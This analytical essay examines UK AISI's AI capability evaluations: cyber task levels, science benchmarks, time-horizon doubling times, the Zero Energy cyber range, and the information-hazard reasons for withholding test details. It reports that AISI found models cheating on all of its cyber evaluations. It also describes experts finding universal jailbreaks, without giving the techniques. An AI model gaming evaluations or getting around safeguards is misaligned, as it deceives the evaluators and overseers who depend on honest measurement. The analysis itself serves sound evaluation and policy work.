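AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels by the skill a person would need to complete them. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the number of tasks at each level in a set of 70 that AISI uses for comparisons over time. The last column shows how much each task contributes to its level's score.

| Level | Skill needed | Tasks | Weight of one task |
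|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Some technical background, little or no security knowledge | 18 | 5.6 points |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years of security work | 25 | 4 points |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 | 5.3 points |
| Expert | At least 10 years | 8 | 12.5 points |

The Trends Report defines the apprentice level inconsistently, as less than one year of experience in its list of milestones and as one to three years in its glossary. The glossary's definition is probably the right one, since AISI used it again in July 2026.

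Scores on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 per cent in late 2023 to 50 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, which is too large a rise to be noise. With 25 independent tasks, the standard error of a 50 per cent score would be at most about 10 points. It would reach that maximum if the model always solved half the tasks and never solved the others.

AISI's expert-level milestone is weaker evidence. A model first completed an expert-level task in the second quarter of 2025. If the set contained eight such tasks and the model attempted each one ten times, a single success in 80 attempts, or just over 1 per cent, would have been enough to reach the milestone.

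The software tasks came from AISI's tests of autonomy. AISI asked experts how long each task would take a person and divided the tasks into three groups: up to 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, and longer than an hour. In the longest group, the best success rate rose from under 5 per cent in late 2023 to 42 per cent in mid-2025. The tasks were well-scoped, meaning the goal was clear from the start, which is often not true of a programmer's work. The longest group also has no upper limit, so readers can't tell whether models succeeded mainly on 70-minute tasks or also on much longer ones.

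Models overtook the experts on AISI's biology questions in early 2024, after scoring about 40 per cent below them in 2022, and on its chemistry questions in the third quarter of 2024. Both question sets are large, so the results depend much less on which questions happened to be chosen than they do in the cyber tests.

AISI also asked questions about experiments that had gone wrong. By late 2025, experts scored 44 per cent and the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher, or nearly 84 per cent. Other language models graded these answers. AISI wrote that checking the quality of such graders was still a major part of its work. If the graders were consistently too generous to models, the error bars would not show it.

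Some of the science tests were closer to real laboratory work. AISI had models write instructions for experiments and graded them on a ten-point scale, where a score below five meant something essential was missing. Models first passed that mark in late 2024, and AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some of the instructions were feasible. Models did less well at designing plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the right DNA sequences online but struggled to put them together in the correct order.

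In a separate study, AISI compared two groups of people without scientific training writing instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible set were 4.7 times as high for those who used an AI model as for those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, these odds would mean a success rate of 54 per cent in the AI group, which is 2.7 times as high. This study is better evidence about misuse than a score on a question set, because it measures how much the model helped people.

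### Why the scores may be too low, or too high

AISI wrote that it may generally underestimate what models can do. One reason is that it did only limited elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and computing budget to get a model's best performance. AISI often could not train a model further, gave it less computing power than the model could have used, and did not always build special software to help it.

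AISI tested how much such software matters in its cyber evaluations. It spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools it gave to one leading model, without changing the model itself. The model's success rate on a set of practice tasks rose by 9.8 percentage points. It also needed only about 13 per cent as many tokens (the small units of text it reads and writes) as before to reach a success rate of 25 per cent. A determined attacker might make the same effort, so AISI's standard scores are better read as what a model can do with moderate help.

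Limited elicitation makes individual scores too low, but it distorts the trend only if it affects some models more than others. It probably does, since AISI found in May 2026 that recent models benefit disproportionately from a larger token budget. A fixed budget would therefore lower their scores more than those of older models and make progress look slower than it is. On the other hand, if AISI's tools improve over the years, some of the rise in scores will reflect better testing.

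AISI's other reason is that it tested updated versions of some models released before 2025 but plotted the results at the original release dates. If a model came out in early 2023 and AISI tested an improved version from the end of that year, the chart would overstate capabilities in early 2023 and understate the improvement from then to 2025. This does not mean that AISI underestimated the newest models.

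Some scores may also be too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer in a way the testers did not intend may get credit for a skill it did not use. AISI's post came seven months after the Trends Report, and it is unclear how much cheating affected the older scores. AISI's list of limitations in December 2025 did not mention cheating.

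### Results since then

The cyber scores are now out of date. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the Anthropic model had a 73 per cent success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Its success rate on apprentice-level tasks was above 85 per cent, according to the trade publication UC Today, compared with the 50 per cent AISI reported in December.

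A few weeks later, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives its expert-level score as 71.4 per cent and that of Mythos Preview as 68.6 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6. All four percentages are consistent with five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If that inference is correct, GPT-5.5 had only three more successes than Mythos Preview in 105 attempts. Differences this small are a poor basis for ranking models, and perhaps Mythos Preview's earlier score of 73 per cent is no cause for concern either.

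These scores do not continue the December lines exactly. For the expert-level chart in April, AISI allowed models up to 50 million tokens per attempt, twenty times the budget it used for its long-running chart of easier tasks. Part of the improvement on harder tasks may therefore come from the larger budget. Comparisons between models seem less sensitive to the budget. In July, AISI matched open-weight models with the closed models that performed most like them, and the closest matches stayed the same when it used the larger budget and its full set of 96 tasks.

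Models also made progress on longer simulated attacks. In December 2025, AISI reported results for the first three stages of a nine-stage attack, and success rates on the second and third were low. By April, Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three out of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the increase could be luck. But the newer version also solved a second simulated network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. If AISI plotted the newer version's results at the model's original release date, the chart would show this progress earlier than it happened.

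Outside cyber security, no newer curves have replaced the ones for chemistry and biology. For software, AISI's May post used external data on time horizons, the length of task that models can complete at a given success rate. The post did not update the 42 per cent figure for tasks longer than an hour.

The older cyber tests are reaching saturation, the point at which scores are too high to separate the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in the May set on every attempt, even with the small token budget. A best-so-far line has to flatten as it approaches 100 per cent, which readers could mistake for a slowdown in AI progress. AISI is building harder simulated networks, some with active defenders. Unless it can also test older models on these networks, it will have to start a new trend line for the scores from them.

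## Time horizons and doubling times: the most quoted figure and its revisions

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Unlike a percentage score, which cannot exceed 100, it has no upper limit. The doubling time is how long it takes for the horizon of the best models to double. In December 2025 AISI put the doubling time for cyber tasks at about eight months, and it has since revised the figure.

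### How a success curve gives a time horizon

AISI took its method from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gave 170 tasks to AI models released between 2019 and 2025. The shortest tasks take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. Each model attempted each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's results, which one can write as:

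p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h, whatever the value of β. Plotted against the logarithm of t, p follows a logistic curve, an S-shape that falls from near 100 per cent for very short tasks to near zero for very long ones. On a logarithmic scale, the step from one minute to two is the same size as the step from one hour to two.

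If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 15-minute tasks, 67 per cent on half-hour tasks and 20 per cent on four-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50 per cent horizon. With a flatter curve, where β is 0.5, the 80 per cent horizon would be less than four minutes. In METR's data the 80 per cent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent ones, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

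The choice of success rate affects the doubling time much less. If β is the same for every model, the 80 per cent horizon is always the same fraction of the 50 per cent horizon, so both have the same doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days at 50 per cent and 204 days at 80 per cent.

### Where the human times come from

METR hires skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated that using ordinary averages would increase its task lengths by about 25 per cent. The task lengths would rise further if METR also counted failed attempts, for example by treating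 a person who gave up after six hours as evidence that the task takes longer than that.

The people METR times are also new to the project. On some repairs to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A one-hour task is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer an hour, and perhaps takes someone who knows the system only a few minutes.

The AI Security Institute based the cyber horizons in the Trends Report on experts' estimates of how long each task would take, without timing anyone. By May 2026 it had timed experts on over a third of its tasks. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that, where it had both estimates and measured times, 80 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task that an expert puts at two hours could take 30 minutes or eight hours.

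Over many tasks, some of these errors cancel out. They matter more for the longest tasks, because there are few of them and because overestimated tasks are more likely to rank among the longest. METR expects this to inflate the 50 per cent horizons of the strongest models. When METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, 31 were at least eight hours long, but it had measured human times for only five of those.

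Even perfectly accurate human times might not track how difficult tasks are for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. But if difficulty follows the same pattern in AISI's cyber tasks, which is unknown, some of the growth in AISI's horizons came in a range where longer tasks are barely harder for AI.

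### The arithmetic of doubling

If the horizon is h0 today and doubles every T months, then after t months it is:

h(t) = h0 × 2^(t/T)

If a one-hour horizon doubles every eight months, it doubles three times in two years and reaches eight hours, a working day. If it doubles every 4.7 months, AISI's estimate of February 2026, it doubles 5.1 times in two years and reaches about 34 hours, almost a working week.

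The table also includes 4.1 and 5.0 months, the lowest and highest values AISI got when it recalculated the February estimate leaving out one model at a time. The last column shows how long the time horizon would take to grow from one hour to a 35-hour week at each doubling time.

| Doubling time | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years | Time to reach 35 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 hours | 8 hours | 41 months |
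| 5.0 months | 5.3 hours | 28 hours | 26 months |
| 4.7 months | 5.9 hours | 34 hours | 24 months |
| 4.1 months | 7.6 hours | 58 hours | 21 months |

Suppose a government wants new rules in force before models can complete a week's worth of expert cyber work, and a law takes two years from consultation to taking effect. If the time horizon doubles every eight months, the government could wait more than a year before starting, but if it doubles every 4.7 months, the government would have to start now. The law would arrive three months late with a doubling time of 4.1 months and two months early with 5.0 months, and which of those two estimates applies depends on whether a single model is included.

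An error in today's horizon matters less than an error in the doubling time. If the true horizon is half an hour rather than an hour, every date in the table moves later by one doubling time, whereas an error in the doubling time has a larger effect the further ahead the projection goes.

All this assumes that T stays constant. One of the METR paper's main authors wrote in the January note that there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, since an AI that could do anything a person can would have an infinite horizon. But there is little data on how that would happen. In one well-known forecasting model, changing the assumption about how it would happen moves the predicted arrival of an AI that can fully automate coding from 2028 to 2050.

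### AISI's estimates from December 2025 to May 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) Trends Report gave a doubling time of "roughly eight months, as an estimated upper bound", for the length of tasks that models complete half the time. An upper bound on the doubling time means that progress is at least this fast, though a hurried reader could mistake it for a limit on the speed of progress. AISI left this qualification out of the executive summary and wrote there that "performance" in some areas was doubling every eight months. The length of the tasks was doubling, not the success rate, which could not double every eight months for long.

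AISI also wrote that the horizon had grown from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. Readers need the exact values to check the estimate, because growth from ten minutes to an hour would mean a doubling time of about 11 months, while growth from 6 minutes to 68 would mean eight.

In February 2026 AISI made a new internal estimate of the doubling time, 4.7 months, which it published in May. The estimate was for an 80 per cent success rate and covered the period since reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, appeared in late 2024. AISI says its earlier estimate was eight months at both 50 and 80 per cent, so the different success rate does not explain the drop.

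The different period may explain part of the revision. The chart in the Trends Report goes back to early 2023, and a single line through the whole period averages slower early progress with faster recent progress. If progress sped up in late 2024, starting the line there would shorten the doubling time even without any new models. AISI called the change an acceleration, which is probably right, but it did not show how much of the revision came from new models and how much from the later start.

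Readers can also easily mix up the two success rates. In the December report, the best models had a horizon of over an hour by mid-2025. In May, AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model released in September 2025, a horizon of 16 minutes. The figures differ because the first is for 50 per cent success and the second for 80 per cent, not because models had become worse. On a curve with β at 1, a horizon of 16 minutes at 80 per cent corresponds to 64 minutes at 50 per cent.

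The February estimate was already out of date when AISI published it, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had done much better than either trend predicted. AISI did not calculate a new doubling time from these results and wrote that it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. This was sensible, since two models are very little evidence for a new rate and both were at the limit of what AISI's tasks could measure.

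AISI found some support for its estimate in METR's data on software tasks, from which it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months at an 80 per cent success rate since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. METR's tasks differ from AISI's, so this is some independent evidence. But both organisations used the same method on a similar selection of models, so a fault in the method would affect both results.

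The doubling time also varied in public accounts. CyberScoop reported approximately five months and kept the 80 per cent condition. The ministers' letter to business leaders gave four months. It appeared in April, before AISI had published its figure of 4.7 months, so the four months may have been a loose rounding or a newer estimate. A one-hour horizon reaches 64 hours in two years if it doubles every four months, and 28 hours if it doubles every five.

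### METR's correction and the 16-hour limit

METR revised its figures on 3 March 2026 after finding a mistake in how it fitted the curves. Its software had penalised steep slopes (a technique called regularisation), which made the curves slightly too flat. For the strongest models, a flatter curve crosses the 50 per cent mark at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent.

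A 20 per cent fall in a model's horizon is about a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. The mistake had also made progress look slightly too fast, because it raised the horizons of strong models while tending to lower those of weak ones. Still, the correction is small compared with the other uncertainties. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the highest-scoring model it had measured, at just under 12 hours, but the estimate drops to 7 hours 11 minutes if only the tasks that METR keeps private are counted.

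METR found that a better record could produce a shorter horizon. When it counted Opus 4.6's few failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50 per cent horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Those failures had flattened the whole curve, and without them it fell more steeply.

The error bars are wide as well. For the previous model, Opus 4.5, METR estimated a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. The January note leaves open whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. It expresses more confidence in the long-run trend, because the trend covers horizons from seconds to hours and an error in any one model's estimate changes it little.

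In May METR added Mythos Preview to its public chart and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". According to Nguyen and Fithian, the chart ends with Mythos Preview. In its February progress report, METR (2026) had already described even the larger set of tasks as "nearly saturated".

To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, an evaluator needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model passes nearly everything, a curve with a horizon of 20 hours may fit the results about as well as one with a horizon of 100 hours. AISI reached this limit sooner because only six of its cyber tasks took eight hours or more, and the longest took 12.

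AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate time horizons. The cap also affects the doubling time, and AISI reported in mid-2026 that raising such caps changes "how fast the frontier appears to move".

### Zero Energy

The other answer to saturation is to build harder tests. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* gave the first results from its hardest cyber range so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than AISI's earlier range, and its builders did not plant a way through it.

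AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. "It was solved the first time we used it," AISI wrote, quoted in The Straits Times. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

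This clearly shows progress but is a poor basis for a trend line. AISI learned that the newer models are much better at this kind of task than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it could not tell from the success rates which of the two Astra models was stronger, or by how much. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with any true success rate above about 78 per cent. The median successful run did, however, cost less with GPT-6.2 Astra ($168) than with its predecessor ($429). Measures like this can keep a saturated test useful for longer, although they depend partly on what a company charges.

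GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. A time horizon would instead be the time a human expert needs for the same work.

AISI wrote that the results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". A perfect score sets only a lower limit on ability, and AISI had seen the models do original security research of a kind it had not observed before. But the test was easier than AISI had intended, because a set-up error gave the models more initial access to the company's internal systems than planned, though no login details. The result is therefore a lower limit on what the models can do once inside such a network, and weaker evidence about whether they could break in. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

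AISI also wrote that there was "currently no evidence" that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow down. This goes further than its statement in May that its fitted trend was not a prediction. The lack of evidence is also a weak reason to rule out a slowdown, because a slowdown would not show up on a test that the newest models always pass.

### From a doubling time to a real attack

AISI does not claim that attacks double in number or severity when the time horizon doubles. In May it wrote that its evidence did not show how these capabilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems. Its earlier ranges were small networks with no defenders, in which the attacker already had a foothold. Zero Energy had better security but no human team watching it, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. A real attacker would have to get past those safeguards, break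 in, and then avoid or outpace the people guarding the network. Clumsy attempts, which carry no penalty in the test, may alert defenders on a real network.

The tasks are also tidier than most work because METR designs them to be self-contained, with clear goals that a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, such as those where the situation changes while the model is working. Horizons can also vary widely between fields. METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen.

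A sceptic can reasonably conclude that headline horizons exaggerate what AI can do in practice, but if growth continues, even a large gap amounts to a short delay. A horizon that is 40 times shorter is 5.3 doublings behind, or about two years at 4.7 months per doubling. Kwa and colleagues found that performance on messier tasks improved at a similar rate, and METR found similar exponential trends in other fields. The more important disagreement is therefore whether the same growth rate applies to defended networks, which neither AISI's tests nor METR's can settle yet.

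A 50 per cent success rate is also hard to translate into risk. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who kept retrying would gain only on the mixed group. Long attacks also require several steps to succeed. If an attack has five steps and the attacker gets one attempt at each, a 50 per cent success rate per step gives a 3 per cent chance of completing it, and an 80 per cent rate gives 33 per cent. But criminals can choose their targets and need to find only one that is weak enough.

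AISI's token cap biases the estimates in the other direction. In its range experiments, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the cap, and expected performance to keep improving beyond that. A well-funded attacker could therefore do more than the capped horizons suggest. Nobody has measured how these biases balance out, so the doubling time is more useful as a reason to review defences often than as a way to predict when a particular threat will arrive.

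### A number that changes between editions

If horizons double every 4.7 to eight months, they grow three- to sixfold in a year, so any horizon in an annual report will be badly out of date before the next edition. The doubling time should stay accurate for longer, because it is constant under steady exponential growth. But AISI had a new estimate within about two months of publishing the eight-month figure, and the public learned of it about three months after that.

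A periodic report can still carry such a number if it also gives the success rate, the period, the token limit and the newest model included. A range would help too, as AISI's "upper bound" did until the summary dropped it. The current value belongs on a page that AISI can update at any time, with dated corrections, much as METR does. A full edition could then recalculate every earlier estimate on the same tasks and explain why they differ, which short posts do badly. Readers would then know how much of the change from 8 to 4.7 months was due to the later starting date.

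Governments can also make their plans depend less on the figure by tying a measure to a test result instead of a calendar date. A revised doubling time would then change when they expect to act, but not what they have agreed to do. Some advice is also sensible whether horizons double every four months or every eight. For example, Engadget reports that after the Zero Energy result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as obsolete.

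## What is withheld, and for which reasons

AISI publishes scores and doubling times, but for its most hazardous tests it withholds the tasks, the marking schemes and the records of what the models wrote. It says someone could misuse these details. That reason is convincing for some of the details but much less so for others, because evaluators also keep tests secret for reasons that have little to do with misuse.

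### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom deliberately excluded false information, so if AISI overstated what models can do, that would be an error and not an information hazard, even if it caused harm.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a skilled person needs to work out the details. Bostrom adds that showing something is possible can make others more likely to succeed in copying it. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to an especially dangerous idea or piece of data, even if it is already public. An attacker has to search through many ways to do harm to find a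 good one, and a warning can shorten that search.

AISI's tests could create all of these. Laboratory instructions written by a model are data. The insight behind a new jailbreak is an idea, and an attacker could use it without seeing AISI's exact prompts. A chart showing which dangerous procedure models help with most would draw attention to that procedure, even if the chart contained no instructions.

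Cutting details removes a data hazard, but readers may still learn the general idea. An adversary who notices the gap may also infer that the missing part is valuable. Bostrom's example of failed suppression is *Spycatcher*, a book by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom calls it rather dull, but it became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Bostrom listed the harms that information can cause without weighing them against its benefits. He did not argue for secrecy in general, and he wrote that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist.

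### Five levels of disclosure

An evaluator can publish much about a test and still withhold some of it. The table lists five levels of disclosure, from least to most, each including the levels above it.

| What the evaluator publishes | What an attacker gains | How a developer could game the test | What an honest reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finding in words | Encouragement to try AI | Hardly at all | Whether the claim fits other evidence |
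| An aggregated score | A rough idea of how reliable models are at a broad skill | By training for that skill in general | The arithmetic, and whether a change is larger than the error bars |
| A description of the tasks | A list of activities that AI may help with | By practising on similar tasks | Whether the test resembles the skill it is supposed to measure |
| The tasks and marking scheme | Expert knowledge contained in the answers | By training on the answers, or blocking the exact questions | Whether the questions are fair, and how other models score on them |
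| Full transcripts and elicitation methods | The models' own answers, and the prompts and tools that produced them | By tuning a model to the evaluator's exact set-up | Whether the grading was right and whether the model cheated |

In the Trends Report, the AI Security Institute (AISI) published mostly aggregated scores with short descriptions of the tasks. It explained that the questions in its troubleshooting tests with photographs come from problems a beginner would have when following laboratory instructions, such as contamination or a confusing instrument reading. This lets readers judge whether the test resembles real laboratory work, but not whether AISI's expected answers are correct.

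The danger rises unevenly from one level to the next. The marking scheme for laboratory instructions, for example, has to set out which parts are essential, so an attacker might find it more useful than the question, or even than a model's answer, which may contain mistakes. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) compares a dangerous project to a puzzle in which the pieces that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous to publish. Unlike an average score, a marking scheme could contain several pieces of such a puzzle.

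Cyber tasks probably carry less risk of this kind, because AISI tests models on mock systems. A solution may teach a technique, but it does not give access to a real network. AISI has released Inspect Cyber, a version of its framework for building and running such tests, and described its self-replication tasks in a public paper. It was more guarded about elicitation. When it reported how much improved tools and instructions helped a model, it listed the parts it had changed but did not publish the instructions.

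Honest readers gain most from the last two levels. With the tasks and the marking scheme, an outside laboratory could run the test on any public model. Outsiders would need the transcripts to find out whether a model solved a task properly or cheated, as AISI has since caught models doing in its cyber evaluations.

### Four reasons for secrecy

An evaluator may keep a detail secret to prevent misuse, avoid test contamination, respect commercial confidentiality or protect national security. These reasons cover different details and stop applying at different times, though people often fail to distinguish between them.

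The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold a detail that would help someone cause harm, such as a biology marking scheme or the wording of a working jailbreak. It hardly applies to an average score. This reason for withholding may hold for decades, because a dangerous procedure stays dangerous until someone develops a defence against it.

Test contamination happens when questions or answers get into a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include a published test. Suppose a model can answer 40 per cent of AISI's 280 or so biology questions. If 56 of them leak and the model learns those answers, it gets all 56 right plus 40 per cent of the rest, so its score rises to 52 per cent without the model being any better at biology. The experts score 38 per cent, so the model would go from scoring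 5 per cent better than them to 37 per cent better.

This reason applies equally to harmless and dangerous questions, but only until the evaluator retires the test. Few people object to such secrecy. Bostrom lists measuring the placebo effect and avoiding research bias among the accepted reasons for keeping people ignorant.

A developer could also game a test on purpose, either to raise its model's score or to lower it. If a high score on dangerous biology would lead to extra restrictions, the developer has a reason to want a low one. It could train the model to fail the exact questions AISI asks while leaving the underlying ability almost intact.

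Commercial confidentiality protects companies that let AISI test unreleased models and study their safeguards. Bostrom calls the risk to these companies an intellectual property hazard, in which a rival obtains a firm's knowledge and weakens the firm's position. Much of the need for confidentiality ends once the company releases the model, though details of its safeguards may stay sensitive for longer.

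Governments also withhold information for national security, a reason that overlaps with preventing misuse but is distinct from it. A list of the attacks a government tests for might not teach anyone how to carry one out, but it could still show a hostile state which threats the government has overlooked. Bostrom calls information that strengthens an opponent an "enemy hazard". Outsiders cannot easily tell when this reason no longer applies, because the government decides.

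A detail may be withheld for several reasons. If AISI retired one of its biology tests, contamination would no longer matter, but misuse still would. If it retired a set of ordinary programming tasks, there might be no reason left to keep them secret. Readers need to know which reasons apply before they can judge whether the secrecy should ever end.

### The reasons AISI has given

AISI gave only one of these reasons in the Trends Report. It wrote in the introduction that it did not disclose the details of high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse", and gave the same reason in the appendix for withholding information about its methods for those tasks. It did not say which tasks it counts as high-risk. In the factsheet, the UK government promised openness but did not explain why any information was missing.

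AISI's earlier reasons for withholding information were quite different. According to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), it kept the details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". Manipulation suggests deliberate gaming, although the same secrecy also prevents accidental contamination. AISI said it would publish a selection of its results, with restrictions on "proprietary, sensitive, or national security-related information". It did not name misuse, the only reason it gave in December 2025, although "sensitive" is so broad that it may include misuse.

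AISI's *Our Research Agenda* is no more precise. AISI wrote that it could not publish the full scope of its methods "due to the sensitivity of our work". It gave no details of its work on dual-use science (research with both beneficial and harmful applications), but it described its cyber tests in general terms and even printed a sample question on criminal misuse, about hiding embezzlement from auditors. AISI evidently considers some subjects much more dangerous to discuss than others.

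The reasons from 2024 probably still applied in December 2025, but readers have to infer this. AISI described its chemistry and biology question sets as privately developed, most likely to keep them out of training data. Companies were still giving it access to unreleased models, so commercial confidentiality probably also played a part. AISI can still name models in some cases, as it did when it published results for GPT-5.5.

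The evidence on national security is more indirect. In May 2024 the AI Security Institute listed the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the deputy national security adviser among its external advisers. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre to identify dangerous scenarios. These links make it plausible that security officials influence what the institute publishes, but they do not show that anyone asked it to remove a result.

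AISI may have left out some details simply to keep the report readable. But because it never said which tasks are high-risk, readers cannot tell whether a detail was left out for that reason or because it is dangerous.

### Jailbreak times without the jailbreaks

AISI's headline finding on safeguards is a good test case for deciding what to publish and what to withhold. Its experts tried to get two leading models, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse, and they found a universal jailbreak for each. The first took 10 minutes and used a weakness that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, which AISI puts at about 40 times as long, and required a new technique.

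AISI published how long it took to break the models' safeguards, but not the techniques or the models' names. It had done much the same in February 2024, when it reported that basic prompts broke some models' safeguards immediately and more sophisticated attacks took a couple of hours.

Withholding the technique removes the data hazard, but an attacker still learns that a public trick was enough to defeat a leading model. Leaving out the model's name offers little protection, because an attacker with the same skill could try the trick on ten leading models in under two hours if each attempt took 10 minutes. (AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop an attack like the second.) But attackers would probably try public tricks first anyway, so AISI revealed very little.

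The public learned that safeguards can be made much stronger. AISI links the improvement to extra layers of defence, such as real-time monitoring of conversations. It also warns that getting an answer from a model may not indicate risk, because the test does not measure whether the answer was accurate or whether a novice could have used it. Publishing the times and withholding the techniques therefore seems right, at least until the developers fix the weaknesses.

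### Unnamed laboratory tasks

AISI's chart of laboratory instructions covers three tasks but describes them only as dual-use biology procedures. A related chart, for the questions with photographs, gives the experts' scores on "anonymised tasks" as 42, 48 and 64 per cent.

These scores would be much more useful to an attacker if the procedures were named. If models did well on one procedure and badly on the other two, the attacker would know which one to attempt with AI's help. As published, the scores show only that models can write feasible instructions for some procedure.

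Withholding details of the tasks hurts honest readers more than withholding the jailbreaks does. Readers can't tell whether the tasks are rare specialist procedures or ones that many students learn, so they can't judge how much danger a rise in the scores represents. The experts' scores help a little, because they show that even professionals found the photograph questions difficult.

Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing hazardous information in the way that most disadvantages bad actors compared with good ones. By that standard, AISI was right to remove the names, but it could have replaced them with labels like those it gives cyber tasks, which show how many years of experience a person would need. Readers could then better judge the importance of the laboratory tasks, and an attacker would learn very little.

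### Whether the trend itself helps attackers

Even a chart with no details could create an attention hazard, because attackers could learn from it that AI has become useful. Lewis and colleagues give two historical examples of this effect. When countries publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took it as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and developed its own. Decades later, American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme.

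Bostrom argues that further discussion of a public idea can still make it more prominent, so a report could draw attackers' attention to AI even though everybody already knows it is useful. A government's judgement may also carry more weight with an attacker than a company's advertising does. The riskiest number in the Trends Report may be the 4.7-fold increase in the odds that people without scientific training could write feasible instructions for recovering a virus. It is probably the figure most encouraging to a novice with bad intentions, but it is also among the most useful to a legislator.

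Keeping the trend secret would also harm defenders. AISI describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between defenders learning of a capability and attackers being able to make practical use of it. If only the government and AI companies knew the trend, banks, hospitals and universities would lose some of that time. Attackers gain much less from knowing the trend, because it doesn't identify a target or weapon and at most might lead them to try a chatbot.

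The case for publishing is clearest in cyber security, where criminals already use AI and defenders can act on a general warning by updating their systems. It is weaker in biology, because fewer people can make good use of a warning. AISI accepted the risk of publishing on biology as early as February 2024, when it reported that models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5 per cent to 60 per cent in two years.

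### The bird flu papers

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had each led a team that altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

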